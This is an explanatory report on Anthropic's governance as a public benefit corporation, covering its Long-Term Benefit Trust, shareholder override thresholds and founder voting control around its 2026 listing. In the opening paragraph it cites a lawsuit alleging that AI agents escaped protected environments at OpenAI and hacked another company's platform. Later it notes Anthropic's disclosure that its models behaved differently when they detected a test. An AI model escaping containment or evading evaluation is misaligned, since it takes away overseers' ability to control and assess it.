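Four nonprofits sued under the Unfair Competition Law on November 12, 2026. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic and OpenAI as defendants alongside Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI businesses. It alleges that hundreds of AI agents escaped from protected environments at OpenAI in July and hacked into another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. The nonprofits are suing PBCs and ordinary companies under the same law, so if they win, they will restrain two PBCs without relying on the balancing duty.

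### Do companies publish the required reports?

The statement that a PBC must give its shareholders every two years is an obvious source of evidence for a shareholder who wants to prove that directors ignored the public. Section 367's ownership threshold covers only suits about balancing, so a smaller shareholder could probably sue a company that failed to provide the statement.

Compliance is harder to measure in Delaware, where private PBCs can share their statements only with shareholders, than in states that require public reports. In an early count published in 2015, the law professor J. Haskell Murray found that fewer than one in ten benefit corporations, the equivalent form in many other states, had produced the report their state required. Many of these companies were small and new, so the finding is a poor guide to what a company with Anthropic's legal staff will do, but it does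 suggest that a reporting duty achieves little when nobody checks whether companies comply.

Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, considers monitoring the weakest part of Anthropic's approach. He points to corporate scandals, such as Enron and FTX, in which insiders knew of the trouble well before outsiders did. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, and that its monitoring does not cover every deployment. In these areas, even the directors may not know the facts a plaintiff would need to prove.

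### Suing over what the company told investors

Shareholders can also sue under federal securities law, even if they own only one share. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement contained an important falsehood, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Investors who buy later on the open market can also sue over false statements, but they must show that the company knew the truth or was reckless about it.

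Investors and regulators have used these laws after failures that hurt the public. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the mining company Vale, alleging that it had misled investors about the safety of its dams before one collapsed in Brazil in 2019 and killed 270 people. Vale settled for $55.9 million the following year. In 2023 a federal appeals court let Facebook's investors pursue a claim that the company had described misuse of its users' data as only a possibility when it knew it had already happened.

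AI developers make many statements that investors could test in this way. Gadinis notes that Anthropic's prospectus opens with a letter in which the founders say they gave up revenue by holding back their most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards. If a specific claim like this from a listed developer proved false, shareholders could sue without having to address how the board balanced competing interests. Suing over a vague promise to be responsible would be harder, because courts tend to treat such language as advertising that no reasonable investor relies on.

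Securities suits punish deception, but a company can take enormous risks while being honest about them. Anthropic's filing has more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including "existential risks to humanity", according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Those warnings would make it harder for investors to claim after a disaster that Anthropic had hidden the danger. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else.

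The money also compensates investors for losses on their shares rather than the public for harm it suffered. It usually comes from the company itself, so current shareholders bear much of the cost.

Still, the threat of these suits gives developers a reason to check their safety claims before publishing them. In Ortutay's article, Gadinis suggested that the pressure on a listed company to be open could be as powerful as the other mechanisms in Anthropic's structure.

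### Shield or duty?

Because enforcement is weak, critics can argue that the balancing duty only permits directors to serve the public and doesn't require them to. Directors who want to put profit first can meet, record that they considered the public, and then go ahead with their plan. Only shareholders can sue, and they have little reason to because they have mostly gained from the decision. If customers or regulators trust a company more because it is a PBC, the status could do harm by making stricter rules seem unnecessary.

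Defenders of the form can reply that its main purpose is to protect directors who already want to serve the public. *Drakes Landing* shows that this protection works, since MPower's directors defeated a suit by investors who stood to lose most of their share of the company. Greater liability might also make boards worse, because directors who expected one side to sue them for releasing a model and the other to sue them for withholding it would be tempted to choose whichever option was easier to defend in court.

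The word "duty" may still have some effect. Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm that advises many large companies, wrote in its summary of the decision that PBC directors "can and must" balance the three interests. A board that hears this from its own lawyers will probably discuss the public's interests and record that it did so, even if it never expects a lawsuit. It is much harder to tell how much that discussion changes the board's decisions.

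The statute and the record both support the view that the duty mainly protects directors. The legislature never gave the public a right to sue, and its 2020 changes gave directors more protection. Making the duty easier to enforce would not necessarily help the public. As long as only shareholders can sue, most of the people able to enforce it would be investors, and the first investors to test the duty in court were asking for more money.

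## How was Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust designed to work?

If the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust think that the directors they elected are neglecting the public, they can replace those directors without anyone having to win a lawsuit.

Anthropic announced the Trust in September 2023, but the idea dates from 2021. Documents for an early funding round that year provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. The company and its advisers spent much of the time in between looking for weaknesses in the plan. Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and said it was not yet ready to recommend the design to others.

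Anthropic expected the Trust to stay out of everyday decisions and ordinary commercial strategy. The trustees were meant to focus on extreme events, for example by making sure executives had good reason to test new models for catastrophic risks, even if a rival reached the market first.

### A trust with no beneficiaries

Anthropic's Trust is a purpose trust, which means its trustees use the property they hold, a special class of shares, to achieve an aim. In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for particular people, such as a child who has inherited money. The child can sue if the trustees waste it.

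That aim mirrors the balancing duty of Anthropic's directors. The trustees must use their powers so that the company balances the same three interests responsibly. Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that nothing requires the trustees to ignore profit, and that they could always choose to put it first.

A purpose trust has no beneficiary to enforce it, so Delaware law lets the trust agreement give someone else that right. According to Morley and colleagues, the Trust's agreement gives it to the company and to groups of shareholders who have owned a minimum percentage of the company for a minimum period. They did not reveal either figure. No attorney general supervises the Trust, because it is not a charity.

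The public therefore has no more power to sue the trustees than to sue the directors. If the trustees did too little for the public, only the company they are supposed to watch, or its investors, could sue them. The company and its investors would have a much stronger motive to sue if the trustees cost shareholders a lot of money. But the Trust's purpose is so broad that a breach would be hard to prove in either case.

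The Trust is a "common law" trust, which people can set up by private agreement without filing anything with the state. Anyone can get a copy of Anthropic's charter from Delaware, but the company kept the trust agreement private. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported four weeks before the listing that the Trust's rules were still undisclosed. Outsiders have inferred most of what they know from the charter and from what Anthropic and its lawyers chose to publish.

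### From one director to a majority

Anthropic created the Trust's Class T shares in 2023, when it closed its Series C funding round. The shares carry no claim on profits, but they give the Trust the right to elect certain directors and, apparently, to remove them at any time without giving a reason. At the same time, Anthropic gave Series C and later investors a board seat of their own.

The Trust's share of the board grew in stages:

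| Seats the Trust could fill | Condition in the charter | When the right began |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | None | Autumn 2023 |
| Two of five | May 2026, or sooner if Anthropic raised $5 billion | July 2024 |
| Three of five | May 2027, or sooner if Anthropic raised $6 billion | November 2024 |
| Four of seven | Enlargement of the board | By April 2026 |

The 2024 dates come from *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch by Zach Stein-Perlman, who had obtained the charter. Anthropic raised money so quickly that the Trust gained its right to a majority two and a half years before the deadline. A reader's comment on another copy of the post quotes the charter's rule that the last stage began eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion. The board must have made that determination in about March 2024.

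Anthropic gave two reasons for phasing in the Trust's power. A gradual start left time to correct mistakes in an untested structure. The company also thought that a young business works best with few people to consult, but that Anthropic would need more checks as its effects on society grew.

According to Fried and Reiter, any change in the size of the board needed the Trust's consent, unless the Trust elected at least half of the new directors. The other shareholders therefore could not outvote the Trust's directors by adding more of their own. When the board grew from five seats to seven, the Trust received one of the two new seats and kept its majority.

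### Five days' notice

The charter also required Anthropic to warn the Trust before certain major transactions. The company had to give five calendar days' notice before a transfer of shares carrying at least half of the total votes. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), it also had to warn the Trust before the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model.

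Fried and Reiter's comparison with OpenAI lists only one corporate decision that the Trust could veto, a change in the company's public benefit. In most cases the Trust could block a decision only through its directors, although *Bilanz* described it as able to block important decisions. The right to notice would give the trustees five days to persuade those directors to vote against a deal, or to replace them with people who would.

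A separate agreement with Anthropic also lets the trustees ask for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse, for example, to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense far greater than the benefit to the Trust. The right to ask could matter more than the five days' notice because it lets trustees investigate a problem before anyone proposes a deal, though they have to know enough to ask.

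### How trustees are chosen and paid

The Trust has five seats for voting trustees. A Delaware trust company also serves as an administrative trustee, with narrow powers meant to ensure that the Trust is governed by Delaware's law and courts. Anthropic's board chose the first five voting trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the serving trustees have chosen new ones after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive.

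Trustees serve one-year terms, so the other trustees must decide each year whether to keep them. Trustees own no Anthropic shares and receive no part of its profits. Anthropic pays them only for their time and service. Fried and Reiter understand that it also gives the Trust a modest sum for expenses.

This arrangement removes trustees' most obvious reason to favor profit but gives them no financial reason to favor the public. Nobody outside the Trust reviews their performance on the public's behalf. Anthropic's leaders cannot appoint a trustee, but they take part in every search. A trustee who wants another term needs the support of the other trustees, who may value good relations with the company.

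### The override

Anthropic's announcement mentioned "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The company did not announce the percentages, but Stein-Perlman found thresholds in the charter that two kinds of vote could meet.

| Vote needed to change the Trust's rights in the charter | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
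|---|---|---|
| **Single vote:** all voting shares except the Trust's | 75% | 85% |
| **Separate votes:** founders' voting common shares | Majority | 75% |
| Series A preferred shares | Majority | 50% |
| Other voting preferred shares | Majority | 75% |

Shareholders could use either the single vote or the separate votes, but the separate votes had to pass in all three groups. Accounts of the override that mention only the rise from 75% to 85% leave out the separate votes. AI Lab Watch found it "odd and misleading" that Anthropic had spoken of large supermajorities, because a simple majority of each group was enough before November 2025.

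The two kinds of vote protected the Trust against different people. Outside investors who wanted to act against the founders' wishes had to win the single vote. In February 2026 each of the seven co-founders owned a little under 2% of the company, or about 13% together. If a fifth of Anthropic's shares carried no vote and the founders held only voting shares, they had about 16% of the votes. That was just enough to block an override that required 85% of the votes, but far too little to block one that required 75%.

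The Trust had much less protection if the founders and investors agreed. If the founders had equal numbers of voting shares, their group's vote required four of the seven before November 2025 and six afterward. The Series A investors might have been an obstacle, because Jaan Tallinn, a longtime funder of AI safety research, led that round. The Trust was supposed to be independent of Anthropic's managers as well as its investors, but the founders were managers and their votes mattered most.

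A charter amendment also needed the support of 75% of the board. On a board of five, that meant four directors, including at least two of the Trust's three. On a board of seven, it meant six, including at least three of the Trust's four. The trustees could have replaced directors who were about to vote for an amendment the trustees opposed. So once the Trust had its board majority, shareholders would have found it very hard to end its powers by amending the charter.

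Shareholders may have been able to change who controlled the Class T shares without amending the charter. If they could rewrite the trust agreement, they could replace the trustees with people they preferred. Morley and colleagues wrote that the charter, the trust agreement and the main contracts between the Trust and the company all used the same "harmonized" amendment process. The charter's thresholds therefore probably applied to the trust agreement too, though it is unclear whether the board also had to approve changes.

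Anthropic amended the charter again in September 2026. loops found no way in the new version for other shareholders to override the Trust, and concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement. Fried and Reiter had also treated the required supermajority as unknown. It is therefore fairly certain that the charter's threshold rose to 85% in November 2025, but less certain that shareholders would have needed 85% to change the trust agreement just before the listing. A new override was introduced with the listing.

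### The directors it elected

The Trust was slow to use its power. It was due to elect its first director in autumn 2023, but Anthropic did not announce Jay Kreps's selection until May 2024. The Trust could fill a second seat from July 2024 and a third from November 2024, but Reed Hastings did not join the board until May 2025. In January 2026, when Anthropic (2026) thanked two departing trustees, the Trust's chair named only Kreps and Hastings as examples of directors the Trust had appointed.

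| Director | Background | Time on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Co-founder of Confluent, a data software company | May 2024 to May 2026 |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | From May 2025 |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of Novartis, a drug company | By April 2026 |
| Chris Liddell (probably elected by the Trust) | Former official in Donald Trump's White House | By April 2026 |

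Sources disagree about who elected Liddell. Fried and Reiter wrote that common shareholders had elected him and that the Trust had elected Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its co-founders. Five months later, loops wrote that the common shareholders had elected Amodei and inferred by elimination that the Trust had elected Liddell. The later account fits the Trust's purpose better, because if Fried and Reiter were right, one of the four directors who were supposed to provide independence from management was a senior manager.

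None of the four outsiders was known for work in AI safety, but most had run large organizations. Narasimhan leads a company that must prove its products are safe before selling them, which may be useful experience. He and Liddell made up the board's safety and risk committee when Anthropic filed for its listing, and Hastings was the lead independent director, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a republished Reuters article.

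Kreps resigned in May 2026, and the Trust had not replaced him by October 7. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the September charter, the chief executive breaks ties if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the vote. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, holds one of the seats elected by common shareholders. The Trust still had the right to elect a majority of the board, but while Kreps's seat was empty, its three directors could all vote the same way and still lose.

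### From AI safety to security, law and economics

Anthropic's first five trustees were Paul Christiano, Jason Matheny, Neil Buddy Shah, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson. Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Matheny ran RAND, a research organization that advises governments on security and technology. Shah and Bahl led global health organizations, and Robinson was interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity that supported projects in the effective altruism movement.

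Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, and the Trust took more than a year to replace either of them. In June 2025 it appointed Richard Fontaine, who leads the Center for a New American Security, a foreign policy research group. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined in January 2026, when Bahl and Robinson left. For a time, three people had the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors.

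The Trust later appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Just before the listing it had four trustees, and only Shah remained from the original group. Cuéllar had co-led California's working group on advanced AI models, so the Trust still had some expertise in AI policy. But it no longer had a technical safety researcher like Christiano, even though Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that the Trust was intended to have trustees with expertise in AI safety.

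Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the Trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic expects the trustees to advise its leaders on AI's risks, and they need to recognize a dangerous decision to know when a director should be removed. The change would matter less if they only had to find capable directors, who could then get technical advice from others. A former central banker or diplomat may be better than an AI researcher at resisting powerful people, but will depend more on Anthropic's staff to explain what a model can do.

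### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes how the company will assess the risk of catastrophe from its models and what safeguards it will use. Under the version introduced in October 2024, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough for the company to proceed. They had to share their decision and the evidence for it with the board and the Trust before going ahead. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Trust. By mid-2026, the Trust could also ask for outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers.

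These rights fill an important gap, because the charter's notice provisions do not clearly cover an ordinary product release, but the company still makes the decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's policy scored highest, at 34%, and was the only one to describe in detail a role like that of a chief risk officer. Most policies left it unclear who could make or veto the final decision. Anthropic's was clearer, but it named two of the company's own executives.

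In February 2026, Anthropic narrowed its commitment to pause work on a model that might be dangerous, saying it would no longer pause if a competitor had released a comparable or better one. Consultation allowed the trustees to object to such a change, but to stop it they would have had to persuade or replace enough directors.

The trustees would face the same problem with the risky release in the earlier example. If the evidence persuaded them that the model should be held back, they could ask their four directors to block it. If the directors refused, the trustees could remove them, but would need replacements ready, because until then the board would consist only of the three directors elected by shareholders. The Trust has often taken many months to fill a seat, so threatening to remove directors would probably work better than removing them.

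### Was the Trust powerless?

Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, argued in 2024 that the Trust might be powerless. Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Nobody outside the company knew how large a majority of shareholders could override it, and he thought a few large investors, perhaps including Amazon and Google, might easily reach that majority. Even without a vote, trustees who knew they could lose their powers might avoid provoking shareholders.

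He also suspected that Anthropic was keeping the details secret because they would look bad, since it could have published a percentage with little harm to itself. He suggested letting an independent auditor read the trust agreement and report on it. He accepted that someone might need to step in if the trustees acted illegitimately, and did not argue for giving them as much power as possible.

Anthropic had anticipated part of this criticism in its announcement, where it wrote that a structure like the Trust should be hard to undo but is rarely right the first time, and that the threshold would rise as the company gained experience and the stakes increased. Morley and colleagues defended the override as protection for shareholders against the trustees. These are reasons to have an override, but they don't address the concern that it could intimidate trustees.

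Fried and Reiter agree that the override deters the Trust's directors, which they consider an advantage for investors. But they doubt that shareholders would use it when humanity was really in danger, partly because shareholders would fear public criticism or government intervention. That is plausible for an obvious emergency. In a case like the risky release, where experts could disagree about the odds, shareholders could more easily persuade themselves that the trustees were being unreasonable.

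Later documents settled some of Stein-Perlman's doubts. The charter gave the thresholds for changing the Trust's rights in the charter and excluded nonvoting preferred shares from the count. Amazon and Google held nonvoting shares by the time of the listing, so they were a much smaller threat to the Trust than their combined 28% stake suggested. The appointments of Kreps and Hastings showed that the Trust did elect directors, though later than planned.

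He had also worried that the right to "enforce" the Trust might let shareholders control it. In a comment on his own post, he said an independent person had told him that this was a normal feature of Delaware law and would matter only if the trustees broke the rules. He had not verified this, but it fits how purpose trusts work. He also came to think, tentatively, that the charter's thresholds were reasonable. He kept asking Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, which could still have contained terms that no outsider had considered.

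### Could the Trust's directors dismiss the chief executive?

At most companies, a majority of the board can dismiss the chief executive. Earlier versions of Anthropic's charter made it unclear whether a majority of its board could do so. They required some decisions to have the support of either the director elected by preferred shareholders, Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital, or at least 61% of the directors in office. A private contract, the Investors' Rights Agreement, listed those decisions.

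The Trust's directors could not reach 61% by themselves, because three directors out of five is 60% and four out of seven is about 57%. If the list included dismissing the chief executive, they would have needed the vote of Razavi or another director elected by shareholders. Fried and Reiter warned that the rule could, in theory, cover every major decision. In that case, the Trust's majority could have blocked proposals but would have needed another director's vote to pass its own.

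By September 2026 the charter no longer contained the 61% rule, which had been the clearest obstacle to a dismissal. But loops thought the Investors' Rights Agreement probably still gave Razavi some special powers. A second private contract, the Voting Agreement, might also have limited whom the Trust could elect.

The empty seat was a more immediate problem because, in October 2026, the Trust's three directors would have needed at least one more vote to dismiss Dario Amodei. The only other directors were Razavi, Amodei himself and his sister Daniela.

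## Who controls Anthropic since it went public in November 2026?

Anthropic rewrote its voting rules when it went public. Its seven founders now decide most shareholder votes. The Trust chooses three of the seven directors by itself, and a fourth with the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. The founders cannot end the Trust alone, but they apparently can if enough of Anthropic's employees vote with them. Investors who buy shares on Nasdaq have very little say in these decisions.

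### The listing

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to give the founders voting control, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. It filed its registration statement on October 26. It set the offer price at $83 a share on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026), and trading began the next day.

Anthropic and a few of its shareholders sold 1.127 billion Class A shares for about $93.5 billion. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) gives a lower figure of $81.3 billion, which leaves out 147 million extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately, some of them to its own suppliers. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion and the chip company Broadcom about $1 billion.

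Anthropic published 33 exhibits with its registration statement. They include the trust agreement and an agreement among the founders (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The company had previously kept the trust agreement private.

### Five classes of shares

In the registration statement, Anthropic calls its structure "novel". Three of its five share classes carry votes but no claim on the company's profits.

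| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stock market investors, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, but together never more than 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| F | The founders' company (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
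| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board, with consent needed for one seat | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on "certain limited matters" | None |

The general vote covers almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of directors the Trust does not choose. New Class A shares dilute the votes of other Class A holders but not those of Class F. The same dilution occurs if Amazon or Google sells its Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, because the sale generally turns them into Class A shares.

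The shares in the offering made up about 6.5% of the company. If Amazon, Google and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund hold nearly all the Class N shares, there are roughly 11.5 billion Class A shares, and buyers in the offering together have about 5% of the general vote. Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic warned these investors they would generally be unable to affect the result of a shareholder vote, "regardless of how they vote".

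### The founders' share

A limited liability company owned by seven founders holds the Class F share. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists them as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Christopher Olah, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. Ben Mann is not a member, although Anthropic told Dina it was "still fair" to call him a cofounder (*Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, 2026).

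Each of the seven also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together these shares add roughly 7 percentage points to the 50.1%, so the founders have about 57% of the general vote when they agree. They would keep most of that even if they gave away nearly all their shares, because the Class F vote does not depend on how much of the company they own.

A majority of the founders in the company decides how to vote the Class F share. If they can't reach a majority, its votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while 70% of the Class A votes go against it. Then 70% of the Class F votes also go against it, and it fails by the same margin as if Class F did not exist. Outside investors therefore have real power only when the founders can't reach a majority.

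The chief executive, Dario Amodei, has some extra influence. Two charities that own Anthropic shares have given him the right to vote those shares, and they cannot take it back.

The Class F share lapses once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days. Five of the seven would have to leave for that to happen. If three remained, any two would be a majority and could direct 50.1% of the general vote. If those three included Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are siblings, the two of them could do this without the third founder.

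### The Trust's share and the seventh director

The Trust's single Class T share does not count in the general vote, and the trustees cannot sell it. Anthropic says in its filing that the Trust has no authority to manage the company day to day or set its strategy. The trustees' main power is still to choose directors.

Reports differ on how many of the seven directors the Trust can choose. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, wrote that it could appoint and remove four. According to Ortutay, it elects only three by itself. It nominates the seventh director, but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which she expects the founders to control. The founders' votes decide who fills the other three seats.

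Ortutay's version is more likely to be right. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, also found that one of the Trust's seats needed additional approval under the proposed charter. This requirement would explain why Anthropic wrote that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the company's directors.

Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to make up most of a company's board and to control its nominations. It exempts companies in which one person or group has more than half of the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies for this exemption because of the Class F share, so its founders can help choose the seventh director.

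The seventh director has the deciding vote whenever the Trust's three directors disagree with the founders' three, which could happen over releasing a model or dismissing the chief executive. Neither side can choose this director alone, and the Trust cannot threaten to remove one whose votes it dislikes. The seventh director could therefore be the most independent person on the board.

An empty board seat would probably help the founders, because a proposal to delay a release would fail if the board split three to three. If Anthropic also kept the chief executive's tie-breaking vote when it went public, the founders could gain a majority by refusing to approve anyone the Trust nominated.

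The Trust also had an empty seat when Anthropic filed. Lichtenberg names its four trustees as Neil Buddy Shah, Richard Fontaine, Ben Bernanke and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October 2026. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is not on the list, so he had apparently left. Stubbs advises the US government on national security as a member of JASON, a group of scientists. He gives the Trust more technical expertise than it had a few months earlier, though his research is in astrophysics, not AI.

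### Who can overrule the Trust?

The Trust holds the only Class T share, which the charter gives the right to elect directors. Delaware law lets each class of shares vote separately on charter amendments that would harm its rights, so other shareholders cannot amend the charter on their own to take the Trust's powers away. Before the listing, loops found that the charter allowed Anthropic to turn Class T into ordinary shares, but only if the Trust agreed.

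The trust agreement is a more likely route to control, because a group that can rewrite it could replace the trustees or tell them how to vote.

After reading the registration statement in detail, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the Trust "with the employees". This fits other descriptions of Class E. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that employees would have tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues, and Popular AI describes Class E as voting on "specified protections". Stokel-Walker found that any change to the structure would need substantial agreement from several parties.

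Before the listing, the founders needed the support of outside investors to change the Trust's rights in the charter. They now appear to need the support of employees instead.

Mowshowitz's summary does not give the required majorities, which could matter a great deal. If a bare majority of Class E votes is enough, a popular chief executive might win it within days, but if the threshold is 85%, a fairly small group of worried employees could protect the Trust. Outside investors would also have a veto if the founders needed a large supermajority of the general vote, because they have only about 57% of it.

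The people who can sue to enforce the trust agreement may differ from those who can vote to change it. Sharma reports that the voting trustees, Anthropic and the founders' company can enforce the agreement. Other shareholders need at least 10% of the voting shares, not counting Class F or any shares the trustees own. They must have held that much for a year and keep it until the lawsuit ends.

At $83 a share, 10% of the Class A shares would cost about $95 billion, slightly more than investors paid for all the shares in the offering. A shareholder needs only $2 million of shares to sue Anthropic's directors over the balancing duty. So if the trustees neglected the public, the founders would be the people most able to sue them, even though the Trust is supposed to watch the founders' company.

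### If the Trust's directors delay a profitable release

Suppose Anthropic has a model whose release would be good for shareholders but bad for society. The three directors elected by the Trust want to wait six months for more safety tests, while the three elected by the founders want to release it now.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy leaves the first decision on a release to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, so a release they approve goes ahead by default. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board. A majority of the board could order the executives to wait, but the directors who wanted this would have to know about the release and call a vote in time.

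If the seventh director sides with the Trust's directors, they win by four votes to three. The founders cannot reverse the decision with their 50.1%, because shareholders elect directors but do not manage the company. They also cannot remove the Trust's directors. A lawsuit would probably fail too, because section 365 would protect the directors who voted to wait. The founders' best hope would be to persuade the employees to help them overrule the Trust, but that might take longer than the six-month delay.

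If the seventh director sides with the founders, the release goes ahead. The trustees could replace their three directors, but this would not give them a fourth vote.

The policy does give the Trust a veto in one situation. Sharma reports that the board and the Trust must both approve the company's risk report if Anthropic justifies a release mainly by arguing that its model adds little to the risk other companies' models already create. Boards are likely to use this argument, since a rival will often be about to release something similar.

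The veto is weaker than a right in the charter because executives could avoid it by relying on a different argument, such as the strength of the model's safeguards. The board has also been able to change the policy after consulting the Trust, without needing its consent.

Financial pressure could settle the dispute before anyone votes. Sharma recommends that boards work out in advance how a 90-day delay would affect the company's cash, its promises to customers and its executives' pay. Otherwise, directors with the authority to wait may find that the company cannot afford it. Anthropic kept about $117 billion from its share sales but has promised to spend far more than that on computing.

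### If the founders want a weaker Trust

If the founders wanted to cut the Trust's share of the board to a single seat, they could easily win the general vote, but the Trust would use its Class T share to block the charter amendment. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders would therefore need the employees' support.

It's hard to predict how the employees would vote. Many have a financial reason to support the founders, because they own Anthropic shares and a less cautious board might raise the share price. They also work for the founders, who can promote or dismiss them. But some employees joined because they worry about AI's dangers, and they might think a company trying to weaken its own safeguards had become more dangerous. Employees who leave for a competitor lose any Class E shares, so those who did so in protest would give up their power to stop the change.

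If enough employees agree, the founders win and the Trust loses its majority. If the employees refuse, the Trust keeps its formal powers.

The founders could also weaken the Trust without changing any rules. Their directors on the nominating committee could reject the Trust's candidates for the seventh seat until it proposed someone they liked. Executives could tell the trustees only what the information agreement required.

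The founders could also try to weaken Anthropic's duty to the public instead of weakening the Trust. Delaware lets a company give up its public benefit status with the approval of a majority of its outstanding voting shares, and Class F alone carries 50.1% of the general vote. The founders would first need the seventh director's support, because the board has to propose the amendment. Fried and Reiter found that an earlier charter let the Trust veto a change to Anthropic's public benefit. If the company kept that veto when it listed, the founders would also need the trustees' consent.

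### If outside investors want the Trust abolished

Finally, suppose Anthropic's share price has fallen by half, investors blame the Trust for delaying several products, and every outside holder of Class A shares wants to abolish it. They would have about 43% of the general vote, against the founders' 57%. Amazon and Google could not help the outside holders because Class N shares carry no vote on ordinary matters. The investors would lose regardless of what the employees or trustees wanted.

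A hostile takeover would fail for the same reason. A bidder who bought every share the founders don't own would still be in the minority and could not replace any director without the founders' help.

The investors would have a better chance if no majority of the founders could agree. The Class F votes would then follow the Class A votes, and the investors would win the general vote by a wide margin. That might let them choose three new directors, but they would probably still need the employees' support to overrule the Trust and the board's support to amend the charter.

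Outside investors cannot abolish the Trust as long as the founders want to keep it. Their realistic choices are to sell their shares or persuade the founders. Persuasion would be easier if the founders were also frustrated with the Trust, because investors could then encourage them to seek the employees' votes.

### Is founder control good for the mission?

Founder control protects the company from its investors. Popular AI argues that such control could shield long-term research from demands for faster returns, but also gives a small group lasting power over how safe Claude is and who may use it.

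Such arrangements have become common. According to figures Lichtenberg cites from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points.

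These returns are weak evidence that founder control causes success, though they may reassure investors. Founders of the most promising companies can demand extra votes because investors are eager to buy shares anyway. The figures also measure share prices, so a company that made money by harming the public would count as a success.

The better argument for Anthropic's founders is that money should influence them less than it influences most owners. At $83 a share, each founder's Class A shares are worth about $20 billion, and each has pledged to give away 80% of them. A release that raised the company's expected value by 0.4%, as in the example, would be worth about $80 million to a founder, who would keep $16 million of it. A founder who already expects to keep about $4 billion has little need to risk a catastrophe for that. Giving away more would make the founders more like the trustees,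 who have power but no financial stake.

But founders can have reasons to hurry other than money. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the filing, Anthropic's business plan is built on using AI to develop better AI, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. A founder who believes the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead might approve a risky release on principle, and giving money away would not change that belief.

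The founders are a poor check on management because they are also managers. Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay that the Trust can hold Anthropic accountable only up to a point. It cannot control its directors' everyday decisions. Trustees who object to those decisions can only try to replace the directors, and they "may not be able to remove a majority".

Frazier is more enthusiastic, and called the structure "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we’ve seen". He also called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees might have helped preserve the mission, or might raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Most of the first trustees have since left, but their replacements were chosen through a chain of appointments that began with Anthropic's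 board.

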